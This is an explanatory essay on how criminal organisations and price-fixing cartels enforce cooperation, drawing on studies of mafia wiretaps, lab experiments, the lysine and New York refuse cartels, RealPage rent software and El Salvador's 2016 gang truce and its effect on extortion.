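When the Camorra boss Augusto La Torre decided to have a low-level drug dealer killed, he assembled eight of his men and ordered each to fire at least one shot, as eastwest's *Shared violence keeps the peace* recounts. The writer Roberto Saviano treated the order as savagery, but the sociologists Paolo Campana and Federico Varese thought it had a practical purpose, because it made every man in the squad a hostage to the others. The arrangement is weaker where prosecutors offer leniency to an accomplice who talks.

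### Wiretaps from Naples and Rome

Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, looked for this kind of bond in police wiretaps of a Camorra clan based about 50 kilometres north of Naples and a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the 1990s. Campana summarized the data in *A matter of mistrust*, an article for the magazine of the RCMP, Canada's national police. The transcripts contained about 1,400 contacts among 51 members of the clan and 295 among 22 members of the Russian group.

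The two sociologists asked whether members cooperated more if they had shared information about violent acts, and whether relatives cooperated more than other members. They regarded both ties as hostages. A man who knows about a murder can report the killer, and a gang that knows where a member's brother lives can easily punish the brother. Relatives may also cooperate because they want the family business to do well.

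Campana and Varese represented each group as a set of grids, with a cell for every pair of members. One grid showed how often the two people were in contact, another whether they had shared information about violence, and another whether they had family ties. The clan's 51 members made 1,275 possible pairs. These pairs are not independent observations, because each member appears in 50 of them, and a talkative member can raise the amount of contact in all 50. An ordinary regression would therefore make the results look more certain than they are. Campana and Varese instead used the quadratic assignment procedure, which repeatedly shuffles the members' names on a grid and recalculates the result. A link is unlikely to be due to chance if it is stronger in the real grids than in nearly all the shuffled ones.

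In both groups, pairs who had shared information about violence were in contact more often, and this link was stronger than the link between kinship and contact. It also appeared in work that required no violence, such as finding clean bank accounts. In extracts published by Washington Monthly, Campana and Varese also report that clan members were in contact more often when both were close relatives of the boss. They concluded that criminals rely on family when they have nothing better, much as businesses hire relatives when they can't judge strangers on merit.

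The data don't fully support that conclusion. Two men who already trust each other are more likely to discuss a murder on the phone, so cooperation may have led to the sharing of secrets. Both measures also came from the same tapped calls, and people who talk more have more chances to mention violence. Checking the non-violent work separately reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Rank could also explain part of the link, because senior members hear about violence and coordinate most of the business.

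Frequent contact also doesn't prove loyalty. The wiretaps can't show how many members would have cheated or informed if nobody had known about their crimes. And the two groups that the police tapped may differ from those that avoided surveillance.

Kinship looks more important in a larger study of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, whose basic units are families. Calderoni, Lerner and Bright (2025), in *The dynamics of criminal collaboration*, analysed meetings and phone calls from three police investigations. After accounting for clan membership, leadership and earlier contact between the same people, they found that a meeting in which everyone was related was about 4 to 13 times as likely as a similar one with no relatives. They didn't measure shared knowledge of violence, so their study can't show which tie is stronger, but family ties still matter in some mafias.

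### Hawks and doves in the laboratory

An experiment can separate the effect of compromising information from the effects of friendship and rank. Gambetta and Przepiorka ran one with 186 students in Bologna, who played a game modelled on a robbery. Two players each decided whether to trust the other or stay out. If either stayed out, both received €4.50. If both trusted, a coin toss decided who held the loot. That player could share it, so that each received €6.50, or keep it all, gaining €8.50 while the other lost €1. A player who expected both of them to be selfish would stay out, because joining would earn only €3.75 on average.

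After eight rounds, the experimenters labelled the 94 students who chose to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". The students then played more rounds, each with a random partner. For about half of the students, the label became compromising information. If a hawk's label was known and both players had chosen to trust, the partner could pay €0.50 after the round to take €4 from the hawk. Two known hawks could also each choose to impose the penalty only if the other did, so a hawk who penalized the other could be penalized in return.

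In this game, a player who cheats earns €8.50 instead of €6.50, a gain of €2. With a penalty of €4, loyalty pays only if the chance of punishment is above 50%. But a purely selfish hawk would never pay €0.50 to punish a stranger after the money was gone, so the threat worked only if enough hawks seemed likely to take revenge at their own expense.

| How partners learned the labels | Penalty available | Hawks who cooperated with other hawks |
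|---|---|---|
| Automatically | No | 23% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% |
| Both hawks chose to reveal | No | 10% |
| Both hawks chose to reveal | Yes | 67% |

The rise from 23% to 39% is the better evidence, because these hawks could not choose whether others saw their labels. The 67% is close to the 75% that doves achieved with each other under the same rules, but it comes from a few hawks who chose to make themselves vulnerable and may already have been unusually shrewd or cooperative.

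Gambetta and Przepiorka had expected hawks to reveal their labels more often when the penalty was available, but the share who did so fell from 44% to 22%. They think people's first instinct is to hide their misdeeds, and it takes training in game theory or harsh experience to see how revealing them can be useful. Career criminals may therefore be better than students at recognizing this. But the students' task was easier in one respect, because the penalty followed automatically when they pressed a button, while a real informer has to convince the police.

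One-sided hostages worked less well. When doves could punish hawks but not the reverse, the share of doves who cooperated with a known hawk rose from 19% to 50%. But the share of hawks who stayed out when they met a dove also rose, from 7% to 55%. They had reason to fear that a resentful dove would punish them for their past even if they now behaved well.

A recruit who hands a gang evidence against himself takes a similar risk, because the gang can use it to demand more than he agreed to. Schelling noted that being unable to make a binding promise can protect people from this kind of pressure. A secret ballot, for example, prevents a voter from proving how he voted, which makes it harder for him to sell his vote but also protects him if somebody is threatening him.

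### Victims of the guarantee

The experiment did not test Schelling's most extreme suggestion, that someone might commit a crime just to create evidence against himself. Gambetta and Przepiorka report that criminal and political organizations sometimes ask recruits to do this. The crime shows that the recruit has the skill and nerve for the work, and it gives the organization proof it could use against him. They describe the evidence for this practice as anecdotal, so nobody knows how common it is.

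If the crime used as a guarantee is violent, it hurts an outsider before the partners have made any deals. Ratings and escrow also help people carry out harmful deals, but setting up a rating or holding a deposit injures nobody. Suppose a recruit commits an assault that does harm equivalent to 150 to its victim, and the gang then trusts him in harmless trades that each earn the insiders 60. The total gain would exceed the harm from the assault only after three trades. If the later trades also hurt outsiders, the net result would be worse.

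This extra harm occurs only when the crime would not have happened otherwise. La Torre had already decided to kill the drug dealer, so ordering eight men to shoot created more accomplices without adding a victim. In many other cases, partners confess to old offences. But when a recruit attacks a stranger to gain admission, the stranger would have been safe if the gang had accepted some other guarantee.

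Relatives can also become victims without having agreed to anything. Campana's article describes how killers murdered eight relatives of Tommaso Buscetta, a Sicilian mafioso, during the mafia war of the early 1980s. The victims included two sons and a brother, and none of the eight had any role in the mafia. The killers murdered more of his relatives after he became a state witness. Such murders may frighten other mafiosi into staying loyal, but a man whose sons are already dead has less to lose by talking.

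Compromising information need not involve violence. Gambetta and Przepiorka mention Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale that requires new members to disclose a highly embarrassing secret, and Chinese businessmen who visit prostitutes together, which is illegal in China and could also get them into trouble with their wives. Gambetta and Przepiorka think the method particularly suits tax evaders and embezzlers, who need to trust their partners but would rather not deal with violent men.

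## Price-fixing cartels and the people who enforce them

Executives who fix prices also depend on partners they can't sue. A cartel member can agree to the high price and then cheat by secretly offering other members' customers a discount.

Suppose five producers each sell 100 tons at $120 a ton, and each ton costs $80 to make, so each earns $4,000. One of them then offers new customers $115 a ton and takes 20 tons of business from each of the other four. It earns an extra $2,800, while each of the others loses $800. If the others would abandon the cartel on discovering the discount, costing the cheat $10,000 in future profits, the discount is profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below 28%.

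Levenstein and Suslow point out in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* that a cartel has to agree on terms and keep new competitors out, as well as catch members who cheat.

### Telling a cheat from bad luck

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, the economist George Stigler (1964) asked why collusion works well in some industries and is impossible in those with many firms. He found the answer in how cartels police their agreements, which he treated as a problem of information. A cartel member usually can't see the prices its rivals offer privately. It can see that it is losing customers, but customers also leave for reasons other than a rival's secret price cut.

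Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare this to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20 may blame bad luck, since with a fair die he would lose that often about 8% of the time. He would lose 40 out of 100 only about 2% of the time, and 400 out of 1,000 practically never, so at some point he should conclude that the die is loaded.

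The same reasoning shows why cheating is harder to detect when a cartel has more sellers. Suppose 600 customers choose at random between two sellers charging the same price. Each seller expects about 300. If one secretly cuts its price and gains 30 customers, the other is left with 270, and chance alone would leave it with that few less than 1% of the time. With six sellers, each expects 100, and a cheat who gains 30 customers takes only about six from each of the others. Chance alone would leave a seller at least six customers short more than a quarter of the time, so none of the other five has much reason to suspect cheating.

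They would learn far more by pooling their sales figures. An honest seller would reach 130 customers by luck less than one time in a thousand, so the pooled figures would expose the cheat at once if it reported its sales truthfully.

### The lysine scorecards

In the early 1990s, the five major producers of lysine, a feed additive that helps pigs and poultry put on muscle, formed a worldwide cartel that lasted until mid-1995. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how it worked, mostly from European Commission decisions. Two of the producers wanted to give each company its own territory, but the American firm Archer Daniels Midland persuaded the others to adopt sales quotas. The 1992 quotas ranged from 6,000 tons for Cheil to 73,500 for Ajinomoto. The members also agreed on prices, including a rise to $1.20 a pound by the end of that year.

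Each seller negotiated privately with each buyer, so the members policed sales volumes. They phoned or mailed their monthly figures to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled "scorecards" for the cartel's quarterly meetings. Companies over their quota had to buy lysine from companies under theirs. These purchases attracted no suspicion, because producers often bought from each other anyway.

Other cartels used similar arrangements. The International Steel Agreement of 1926 even put the penalties in writing.

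| Cartel | Who reported | Penalty for overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Lysine, early 1990s to 1995 | Each producer, to a manager at Ajinomoto | Buy from members below quota |
| Citric acid, 1991 to 1995 | Each producer, to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche | Buy from members below quota the following year |
| Steel, 1926 | Each country, monthly | $4 a ton into a common fund, which paid $2 for each ton below quota |

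The citric acid cartel also hired independent Swiss auditors to check the figures. At a meeting in November 1991, its members decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland. In *How Do Cartels Operate?*, Harrington drew on about 20 European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004 and likewise found that cartels paid more attention to members' sales than to their prices.

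Some lysine producers did lie. Cheil told the Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. Ajinomoto, whose own employee kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, about 5% of its 1992 quota. The cartel still largely succeeded, so its controls didn't have to be perfect.

### Why a member would admit to overselling

A cartel member that reports high sales has to compensate its partners, so it has a reason to underreport. Invoices can prove the sales it reports, but not that it made no others. Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model to explain why members might tell the truth anyway.

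In the model, *n* firms set their prices privately. Each firm then sees its own sales, reports a figure and pays *z* for every unit it reports. The other firms share this money equally. If all firms sell the same amount, each receives as much as it pays, so only firms that sell more than average lose money from these transfers.

The payments discourage undercutting. A firm that takes one sale from a rival pays *z* and also gives up its share of what the rival would have paid. The sale therefore costs it an extra

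*nz*/(*n* − 1).

With five firms and a payment of $40 a ton, each firm sets its price as if production cost $50 more per ton than it does. The cartel can raise its price further by increasing *z*.

To discourage lying, the model relies on the total of all the reports. If the total is low, the members can't tell whether demand was weak or somebody hid sales, and there is some chance that they abandon the cartel. The lower the total, the higher that chance. Truthful reporting is worthwhile if

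*rD* ≥ *z*,

where *r* is the extra risk of collapse from hiding one unit and *D* is the present value of what the firm would lose in a collapse. Suppose a collapse would cost a firm $20 million. Hiding 3,500 tons saves it $140,000 in payments, so it does better to tell the truth if the lie raises the risk of collapse by more than 0.7 percentage points. The model rules out exaggeration too, because a total higher than the market could possibly absorb would also put the cartel at risk.

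The threat keeps members honest only if the cartel sometimes breaks up after a slump, even though nobody lied. Where demand swings widely, these breakups become so frequent that the future of the cartel is no longer worth protecting. In a simple version of the model, demand is equally likely to take any value between a minimum and a maximum. The scheme then works for patient firms if the maximum divided by the minimum is less than *n*/(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of firms. This limit is 3 for three firms but only about 1.7 for five. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many commodity markets meet this condition, because members can adjust for swings they foresee.

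The model explains the quotas, reports and payments well, but its central threat is harder to find in the records because cartel members seldom wrote down what would make them give up colluding. The model also predicts no lying, but at least two lysine producers lied. It assumes that total demand doesn't depend on price, which is plausible for an additive that makes up a tiny part of a farm animal's cost.

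*Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* tests whether such schemes help cartels survive, using 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission since 1980. A simple comparison found no significant link between the lysine-type scheme and duration. But cartels that need elaborate controls may be the ones whose members trust each other least, which would hide any benefit. When the study used language differences between the firms to correct for this, its results fitted the prediction that the scheme prolongs cartels. The correction is valid only if language affects duration solely through the choice of scheme, which is doubtful because executives who share a language may also settle quarrels more easily.

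### A consultancy that ran cartels

Mimoto was poorly placed to guard the lysine figures because he worked for one of the companies he was supposed to check. Producers of heat stabilisers, which protect plastics during processing, gave the job to AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that sold no stabilisers. One of their cartels covered tin stabilisers from 1987 to 2000, and another covered a second group of products from 1991 to 2000.

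PYMNTS reported that AC-Treuhand hosted and attended the meetings, collected and distributed sales data, and monitored compliance. It was also a paid moderator that pressed the members to compromise, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators* (2015). Members also had a legal reason to prefer an outsider. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) explains that a member who supervised the others might have counted as a ringleader, and ringleaders could not claim immunity for confessing.

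In 2009 the European Commission fined the consultancy AC-Treuhand €348,000. The company appealed, and Advocate General Wahl, an adviser to the EU's highest court, sided with it. Mondaq reports that he thought a consultancy could not break the competition rules by helping a cartel in a market where it did no business. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). It upheld the fine and confirmed that the consultancy's service contract was itself an illegal agreement. According to Wired-Gov's *Antitrust* (2015), this was the court's first ruling on firms that organize cartels for others.

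AC-Treuhand is a clearer example than the mafia of trust infrastructure enabling harm. A mafioso who guarantees deals can also threaten his customers or spread distrust to keep them coming back, but the reported facts about AC-Treuhand include neither. Any harm it did to buyers came from making an agreement between willing sellers work better. The amount of harm is harder to estimate, because the same producers might have colluded without a consultant, though less smoothly. One producer eventually reported the cartel to the authorities, so AC-Treuhand did not keep all of them loyal.

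### New York's refuse collectors

Stigler's theory implies that a secret agreement among hundreds of small firms should collapse. Gambetta and Reuter (1996) argue in *Conspiracy among the many* that racketeers can prevent this. Drawing on case studies from Sicily and the United States, they found that the main service mafiosi provide to lawful industries is enforcing agreements that divide the market among independent firms. The racketeers' income is payment for this service. In some cases, perhaps most, the chief beneficiaries are the owners of the firms the racketeers coerce.

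One example is New York refuse collection, which Reuter (1984) describes in *Regulating Rackets*. About 300 private firms, with 800 trucks between them, collected rubbish from shops, offices and hotels. The firms, known as carters, treated each customer as the property of whoever had served it first, and bought and sold customers without asking them. When one carter, Inwood, bought 149 customers from another, Inwood said the deal gave it an exclusive right to serve them.

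The strongest evidence comes from New York Carting, which lost its licence after a bribery conviction. Other firms could have waited for it to close and then approached its customers. Instead, they paid it more than $10 million, although its trucks and other physical assets were worth less than $1 million. Firms often paid about forty times a customer's monthly bill to take over that customer, which makes sense only if they expected nobody else to compete for it.

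A grievance committee of the carters' association heard quarrels over customers, and in Brooklyn a member of the Mafia sat on it. Each carter brought a ledger to show when he had started serving the customer. Two carters forged ledger pages and scuffed them to look old, so the committee began to demand outside evidence, such as bills. A carter who lost but couldn't return the customer had to hand over a similar one or pay cash.

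Informants said most rulings were fair, except when the racketeer had a stake in the case. One had never heard of a carter disobeying the committee in two decades. Reuter attributes this obedience to an implied threat of force, which he infers from the racketeer's presence and from how quickly other cartels with many members have failed, not from a record of beatings. Many of the firms also had close family links and lent each other trucks, so some carters may have had other reasons to cooperate.

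The racketeer's reputation also kept competitors out. None of the three national waste companies had entered the city. In 1972 Brooklyn's district attorney set up an undercover carting firm, which met the kind of retaliation a newcomer would fear. Reuter thought prosecutions could help the cartel, because each one reminded honest competitors of the industry's criminal connections. By his count, investigators had examined crime in the refuse industry in the city and its suburbs at least fourteen times since 1956.

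Reuter estimated the cost to customers from the resale prices. He assumed that in a competitive market a customer would sell for at most ten times its monthly bill, so carters were paying at least thirty months' revenue for the right not to face competition. The industry took in about $10 million a month in 1980, which made this right worth $300 million. To earn a 12% annual return on that, carters had to collect an extra $36 million a year, or 30% of everything customers paid.

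The overcharge was even larger as a share of what customers would have paid without the cartel, at 36/84 or about 43%. The result depends heavily on the assumed return. If carters had accepted 8%, the excess would have been $24 million, or 20% of their bills. Reuter considered his figure a lower bound, partly because it left out the waste in a system that kept efficient firms from expanding. He published it about a decade before prosecutors broke up the cartel, so he based it on the resale of customers rather than a comparison of prices before and after the breakup.

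### Friends instead of auditors

Formal controls are dangerous for a cartel because they leave a record. The European vitamins cartel held annual summits for top executives, further meetings for managers, and quarterly regional talks, and it told participants to destroy their minutes. Jaspers (2020), in *Cooperation against the law*, points out that such internal communication often becomes evidence against the members once somebody exposes them. In 2001 the European Commission fined eight vitamin companies a total of €855 million.

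Jaspers studied Dutch cartels through case files and interviews with investigators from the national competition authority. He found that social ties could largely take the place of formal devices. Competitors who have known each other for years have some idea of who keeps his word, and they can settle complaints by talking. They can then run a cartel without a written agreement.

Cartels can work without organized crime, even in an industry with many firms. Jaspers compared rigged bidding for public construction contracts in Montréal and the Netherlands. The Montréal cartels used violence to exclude competitors. The Dutch builders included their competitors and did not use the mafia, but they still relied on a formal device, secret accounts of the claims that firms had on each other.

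Pressey, Vanharanta and Gilchrist draw a similar distinction in *Towards a Typology of Collusive Industrial Networks*, based on four price-fixing cartels. Some resembled ordinary joint ventures, with group meetings and a management structure. Others relied on contacts between two firms at a time and had little bureaucracy, which made them harder to detect. Members who kept scorecards are the easiest to convict, so prosecuted cases probably make cartels look more formal than they usually are.

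### Rent-setting software

American landlords may have found a new kind of intermediary in RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends apartment rents. In 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company. According to the allegations summarized in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026), landlords who used the software had to share information that competitors normally keep private, such as their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. RealPage allegedly pooled these data to recommend rents and pushed property managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

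This resembles AC-Treuhand's collection of sales figures, but it may lack enforcement, which is central to a cartel. Fortune (2025) reported that landlords don't have to follow the recommendations. If the recommended rent is above the competitive level, a landlord could gain by charging less, and it isn't obvious what would prevent that.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 to learn whether pricing software helped each landlord respond to the market or helped landlords act together. Both would raise rents in a boom, but only better responses to the market would lower them in a slump. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords with the software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more apartments. The software therefore had a benefit that required no collusion.

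But there were also signs of coordination. In neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Higher costs could also produce this pattern, so the two economists modelled renters' choices to estimate the rents that would maximize each landlord's own profit and those that would maximize the users' combined profit. Among users of the same software, actual rents fitted the combined-profit estimates better. Users of two rival products showed no such sign of coordination with each other.

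Calder-Wang and Kim stress that this is not evidence of an act of collusion. They had no access to the algorithms and could not explain how the coordination came about. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) address that problem in a preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. They try to distinguish rents that better information alone could produce from rents so high that landlords could sustain them only by punishing anyone who charged less.

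The federal case ended in a settlement, which the Justice Department announced in November 2025 and a judge approved in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage must stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and must remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. It may still train its models on private data that are at least a year old, but these would be of little use for spotting a landlord who has just cut his rents. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

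Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies. In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled denied the allegations, and the court didn't decide who was right (Angeion Group, official settlement site, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The states' case continues after a judge refused to dismiss it around the start of October. The District of Columbia has a separate case, but a judge there cancelled the jury trial planned for March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

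### How long cartels last and what they cost

The lysine and citric acid cartels each lasted about four years, and the tin stabiliser cartel lasted thirteen. New York's carters were still dividing up customers in the 1980s, nearly thirty years after the city began regulating them to stop the practice. Jaspers notes that European authorities have recently uncovered cartels that had lasted for decades, even though penalties have become much harsher.

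All of these cartels were caught, so they are a poor guide to how long cartels typically last. If the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering a cartel each year, they will catch only 10% of those that last one year but about 65% of those that would last ten. Short-lived cartels will be underrepresented in the records. On the other hand, discovery ends some cartels early, and the best-hidden ones never appear in the records.

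Estimates of overcharges are just as uncertain, because nobody can observe the price customers would have paid without the cartel. Economists have to infer it, and their answers can differ widely, as they do for the rent-setting software.

| Source | Estimated extra rent per apartment |
|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, February 2026 paper | $25 a month |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, slides from the same month | $53 a month |
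| White House economists, 2024 | $70 a month |

$25 a month for each of the 4.2 million apartments that used the software comes to nearly $1.3 billion a year, although Calder-Wang and Kim's paper gives a total of about $1.5 billion. Their slides cover the same number of apartments but give more than double the monthly amount. The White House economists put the cost to renters at more than $3.8 billion in 2023, as the housing group NLIHC reported in *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

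Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in an article published by PYMNTS that the effect should be small because nearly full buildings can't take in many tenants from a rival that raises its rents. In their view, the landlords of such buildings were hardly competing for each other's tenants, so they had little to gain by coordinating.

Prosecutors cited a landlord who had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months, according to ProPublica. A single case can't show what the software contributed, since rents also rise with demand.

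Even an accurate estimate of the overcharge doesn't measure net harm, because much of the overcharge is a transfer from customers to sellers, and the estimate leaves out any waste. In New York, some of the waste was visible because one carter that had bought another's customers left their rubbish piling up outside. Where landlords used the same rent-setting software, some of the waste may have been apartments that stood empty.

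## Truces between gangs and their effect on murder and extortion

Outsiders are sometimes safer when criminals cooperate. Buchanan (1972), in *Defense of Organized Crime*, argued that the public can benefit when a few groups dominate crime. Garoupa (1997), in *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement*, groups this argument with other comparisons of monopoly and competition in the supply of "bads", products society would rather have less of.

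### Buchanan's case for a criminal monopoly

The argument begins with the usual complaint about monopolies, that a single seller charges more than competing sellers would, so customers buy less. This is a loss when a monopoly or cartel sells bread or steel, but if every sale also hurts outsiders, fewer sales mean less harm. The monopolist will raise the price out of greed, even if he doesn't care about the public.

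Suppose a drug costs $20 a dose to supply, and customers would take 100 doses if it were free but buy one fewer for each $1 added to the price. Competing dealers push the price down to $20 and sell 80 doses. A monopolist makes the most profit by charging $60 and selling 40 doses. If each dose does $50 of harm to outsiders, the monopoly turns the trade's net loss to society into a net gain.

| Sellers | Price | Doses sold | Insiders' gain | Outsiders' loss | Total |
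|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing dealers | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 4,000 | −800 |
| One monopolist | 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 2,000 | +400 |

The monopoly leaves dealers and customers worse off by a combined 800 but spares outsiders 2,000 in harm. With these numbers, it is a net improvement whenever a dose does more than 20 in harm to outsiders.

The argument depends on customers buying less when the price rises, but addicts may steal to pay the higher price instead. It also depends on the organization controlling how much dealers sell. If the organization only settles dealers' disputes and leaves them to compete, it makes the drug cheaper to supply. If the cost fell from 20 to 10, dealers would sell 90 doses instead of 80, and outsiders would be worse off.

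Buchanan also argued, based on estimates of what criminals and police spend, that beyond a certain point extra police spending no longer reduces crime in proportion. The police can then watch and control a few large groups more cheaply than many small ones. His argument assumes that the large groups don't use their size to bribe the police.

### When an organization has reason to limit violence

Schelling's argument that a large organization has reason to restrain its members' violence concerns how criminals behave rather than how much they sell. In his talk on crime and economics, he applied the same reasoning to illegal abortion. If abortion was going to stay illegal, he wished it were better organized, because a large organization would have to injure fewer women to protect its reputation. He also compared the tacit understandings between police and criminals to the limits that countries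 at war place on their fighting.

Garoupa's model shows one way this restraint can break down. A criminal organization charges small independent offenders a fee and destroys the businesses of some who refuse to pay. If it knows what each offender can afford, it sets the fees accordingly and everybody pays, so it never has to destroy a business. If it has to charge everyone the same fee, those who earn least refuse and risk being attacked. Tougher policing cuts offenders' earnings, so more of them refuse and the organization may destroy more businesses. Garoupa concludes that tougher enforcement is not always the right response to organized crime.

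A gang truce in El Salvador made it possible to measure what happens to people whose losses don't prompt a police response, such as the customers of a shop that pays extortion.

### The 2016 pact in El Salvador

Two gangs, Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13) and Barrio 18, did much of the killing in El Salvador as they fought over territory. They had more than 60,000 members between them and lived mainly from extortion, with drugs a minor source of income. In 2012 the government negotiated a truce between them, and murders fell by more than half within a month. The government called the truce off the following year, and violence later rose again. In 2015 the country had 103 murders per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world.

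On 26 March 2016 the gangs announced a pact they had negotiated themselves, with help from religious leaders. They agreed to stay out of each other's territory and stop attacking each other's members. A 12-member coordinating committee met to deal with violations. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one gang representative said. Over the next three months the national murder rate fell by nearly half, and it stayed near the new level through 2019.

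Brown, Montero and colleagues studied the pact's effect on extortion in *Market Structure and Extortion*, using the records of a large wholesaler of consumer goods and medicines. Its trucks supplied about 36,000 shops and pharmacies. Before a delivery in gang territory, the driver stopped to meet a gang representative and phoned the company's security team, which confirmed the amount with the gang so that drivers couldn't invent payments. The team recorded 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019, ranging from $0.50 to $140 and averaging about $8. A truck that made any payments paid about $16 a day, roughly half the cost of the driver's labour.

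### Comparing contested and uncontested areas

Before the pact, gangs charged more in places where they were fighting each other. This is weak evidence that a truce would lower extortion, because gangs fight hardest over the places where there is most to collect.

Brown and colleagues therefore compared changes over time. They expected the pact to matter in municipalities the gangs had contested and to make little difference where one gang was already in control. To distinguish the two, they squared each gang's share of the two gangs' killings in the previous three years and added the squares. The result is 1 if one gang did all the killing and 0.5 if each did half. The quarter of municipalities with the highest scores served as the control group.

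After the pact, extortion payments rose by 20–25% in contested municipalities relative to the control group. The increase was gradual and became clear after about four months. It reached 35% in more developed municipalities, with no statistically clear change in less developed ones. Gangs took more at each collection but did not collect more often.

There is good evidence that the pact caused the increase. Payments in the two groups of municipalities had followed similar trends before the pact. Gang killings then fell in the contested areas and barely changed in the others, as expected if the pact stopped a turf war. The estimate was also about 23% when Brown and colleagues compared stretches of the same delivery route, which rules out many differences between routes as the cause. It was slightly higher when they identified contested areas from prisoners' gang membership and home towns instead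 of killings.

The timing of the pact was not random, though. The gangs made it while the government was debating tougher measures against them, and a crackdown could have affected contested areas differently from control areas. Brown and colleagues controlled for one large policing programme, which left the result almost unchanged, but they couldn't control for everything. Their method also measures only the difference between contested and control areas, so if gangs raised their demands in the control areas too, the true effect was larger. The effect may also have differed between street vendors and wholesalers with their own security teams.

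### Why peace raised the price

A truce could have lowered extortion if gangs had needed the money mainly to pay for their war. Brown and colleagues' model explains why it might instead go up. Each gang chooses how hard to fight, *h*, and how much to charge the wholesaler per unit sold, *e*. Fighting wins territory, but it also makes collecting more expensive, because the same men do both jobs and the streets are more dangerous. The model represents this cost as *khe*, where *k* is higher when the police are more active. Customers buy *a* − *bp* units at price *p*. If the gangs fight equally hard, each holds half the territory and charges

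*e* = (*a* − 4*kh*)/(2*b*).

If the gangs stop fighting, *h* is zero and the charge rises to *a*/(2*b*). With *a* = 3, *b* = 15 and *k* = 1, values that Brown and colleagues included in their simulations, the charge rises by 50% and the wholesaler's price by 12.5%.

The result depends on the assumption that fighting interferes with collecting extortion payments. If it didn't, the pact would end the killing but leave the payments unchanged. Police records support the assumption. After the pact, arrests for making threats rose among gang members but not among other people, apparently because the gangs had more time to collect.

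### From the wholesaler to the patient

The wholesaler's margin on deliveries closest to an extortion payment rose by 12%, and it charged shops nearly a dollar more for each extra dollar it paid to gangs. The rise was largest for staple foods, which people keep buying when prices go up, so poor households probably lost the most.

Retail prices for medicines rose by 8% in contested municipalities relative to the others. Hospital visits for chronic conditions that those medicines treat, especially diabetes, rose by 9%. The average municipality had about 15 such visits a month, so the increase was between one and two visits. Total visits for all conditions did not clearly change.

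The wholesaler's extortion payments are too small to explain the 8% rise in medicine prices. Its average trip delivered about $3,500 of goods, so a truck that paid $16 lost less than 0.5% of its cargo's value to gangs. Raising that payment by a quarter, or about $4, would add about 0.1%. Even if the wholesaler charged the full $4 to a single average delivery, worth roughly $150, the bill would rise by less than 3%. Prices of medicines from other wholesalers rose by about as much, so the cause was not specific to this company. Gangs may have charged other suppliers more, or demanded more from pharmacies directly, though the health ministry considered direct extortion of pharmacies much less common. The evidence that extortion payments rose is therefore stronger than the evidence on how that rise affected the prices patients paid.

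Brown and colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the cost of higher extortion cancelled much, and possibly all, of the benefit of fewer murders. This is less certain than their main result because it requires putting a monetary value on lives and tracing the cost of extortion through the economy. Halving a murder rate of about 100 per 100,000 saves about 50 lives a year for every 100,000 people, which is a very large benefit compared with the harm from higher grocery prices.

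But the pact did not always benefit the people it harmed. It mainly reduced killings between gangs and had no clear effect on robbery, petty theft or domestic violence. Many of those it saved must have been members of the gangs that made the agreement, though their neighbours also had fewer gunfights to fear. In one poll about the earlier truce, 47% of Salvadorans said that it mainly benefited the gangs, and 16% said that it benefited the general population.

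The gangs have since lost most of their power. In March 2022 they killed 87 people in three days, and President Nayib Bukele's government declared a state of emergency that suspended basic legal protections. By the end of 2024 police had arrested more than 80,000 people. Officially, there were 114 murders that year, or about two per 100,000 people. Murders fell much further than they had after the pact, but human rights groups have documented arbitrary arrests and hundreds of deaths in custody.

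### Selling a harmful good and taxing a useful one

Buchanan's reasoning gives the opposite result when the product is medicine. Suppose a medicine has the same costs and demand as the drug in the earlier example but harms nobody. Without extortion, pharmacies sell 80 packets at 20 each, and customers gain 3,200. A gang that demands 40 a packet raises the price to 60 and reduces sales to 40 packets. It collects 1,600, while the customers' gain falls to 800. The gang makes the same calculation as the drug monopolist, but here the drop in sales harms sick people.

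The effect on outsiders depends on which product becomes more expensive, not on whether the gang sells it or taxes it. If a prison gang taxes heroin dealers, the dealers may charge more and sell less, which helps outsiders in the way Buchanan described. This doesn't hold if the gang's protection lowers the dealers' costs by more than the tax. But gangs can also extort businesses that sell something useful, as the Salvadoran gangs did when they collected from companies that delivered food and medicine.

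### Gang rule in São Paulo and Medellín

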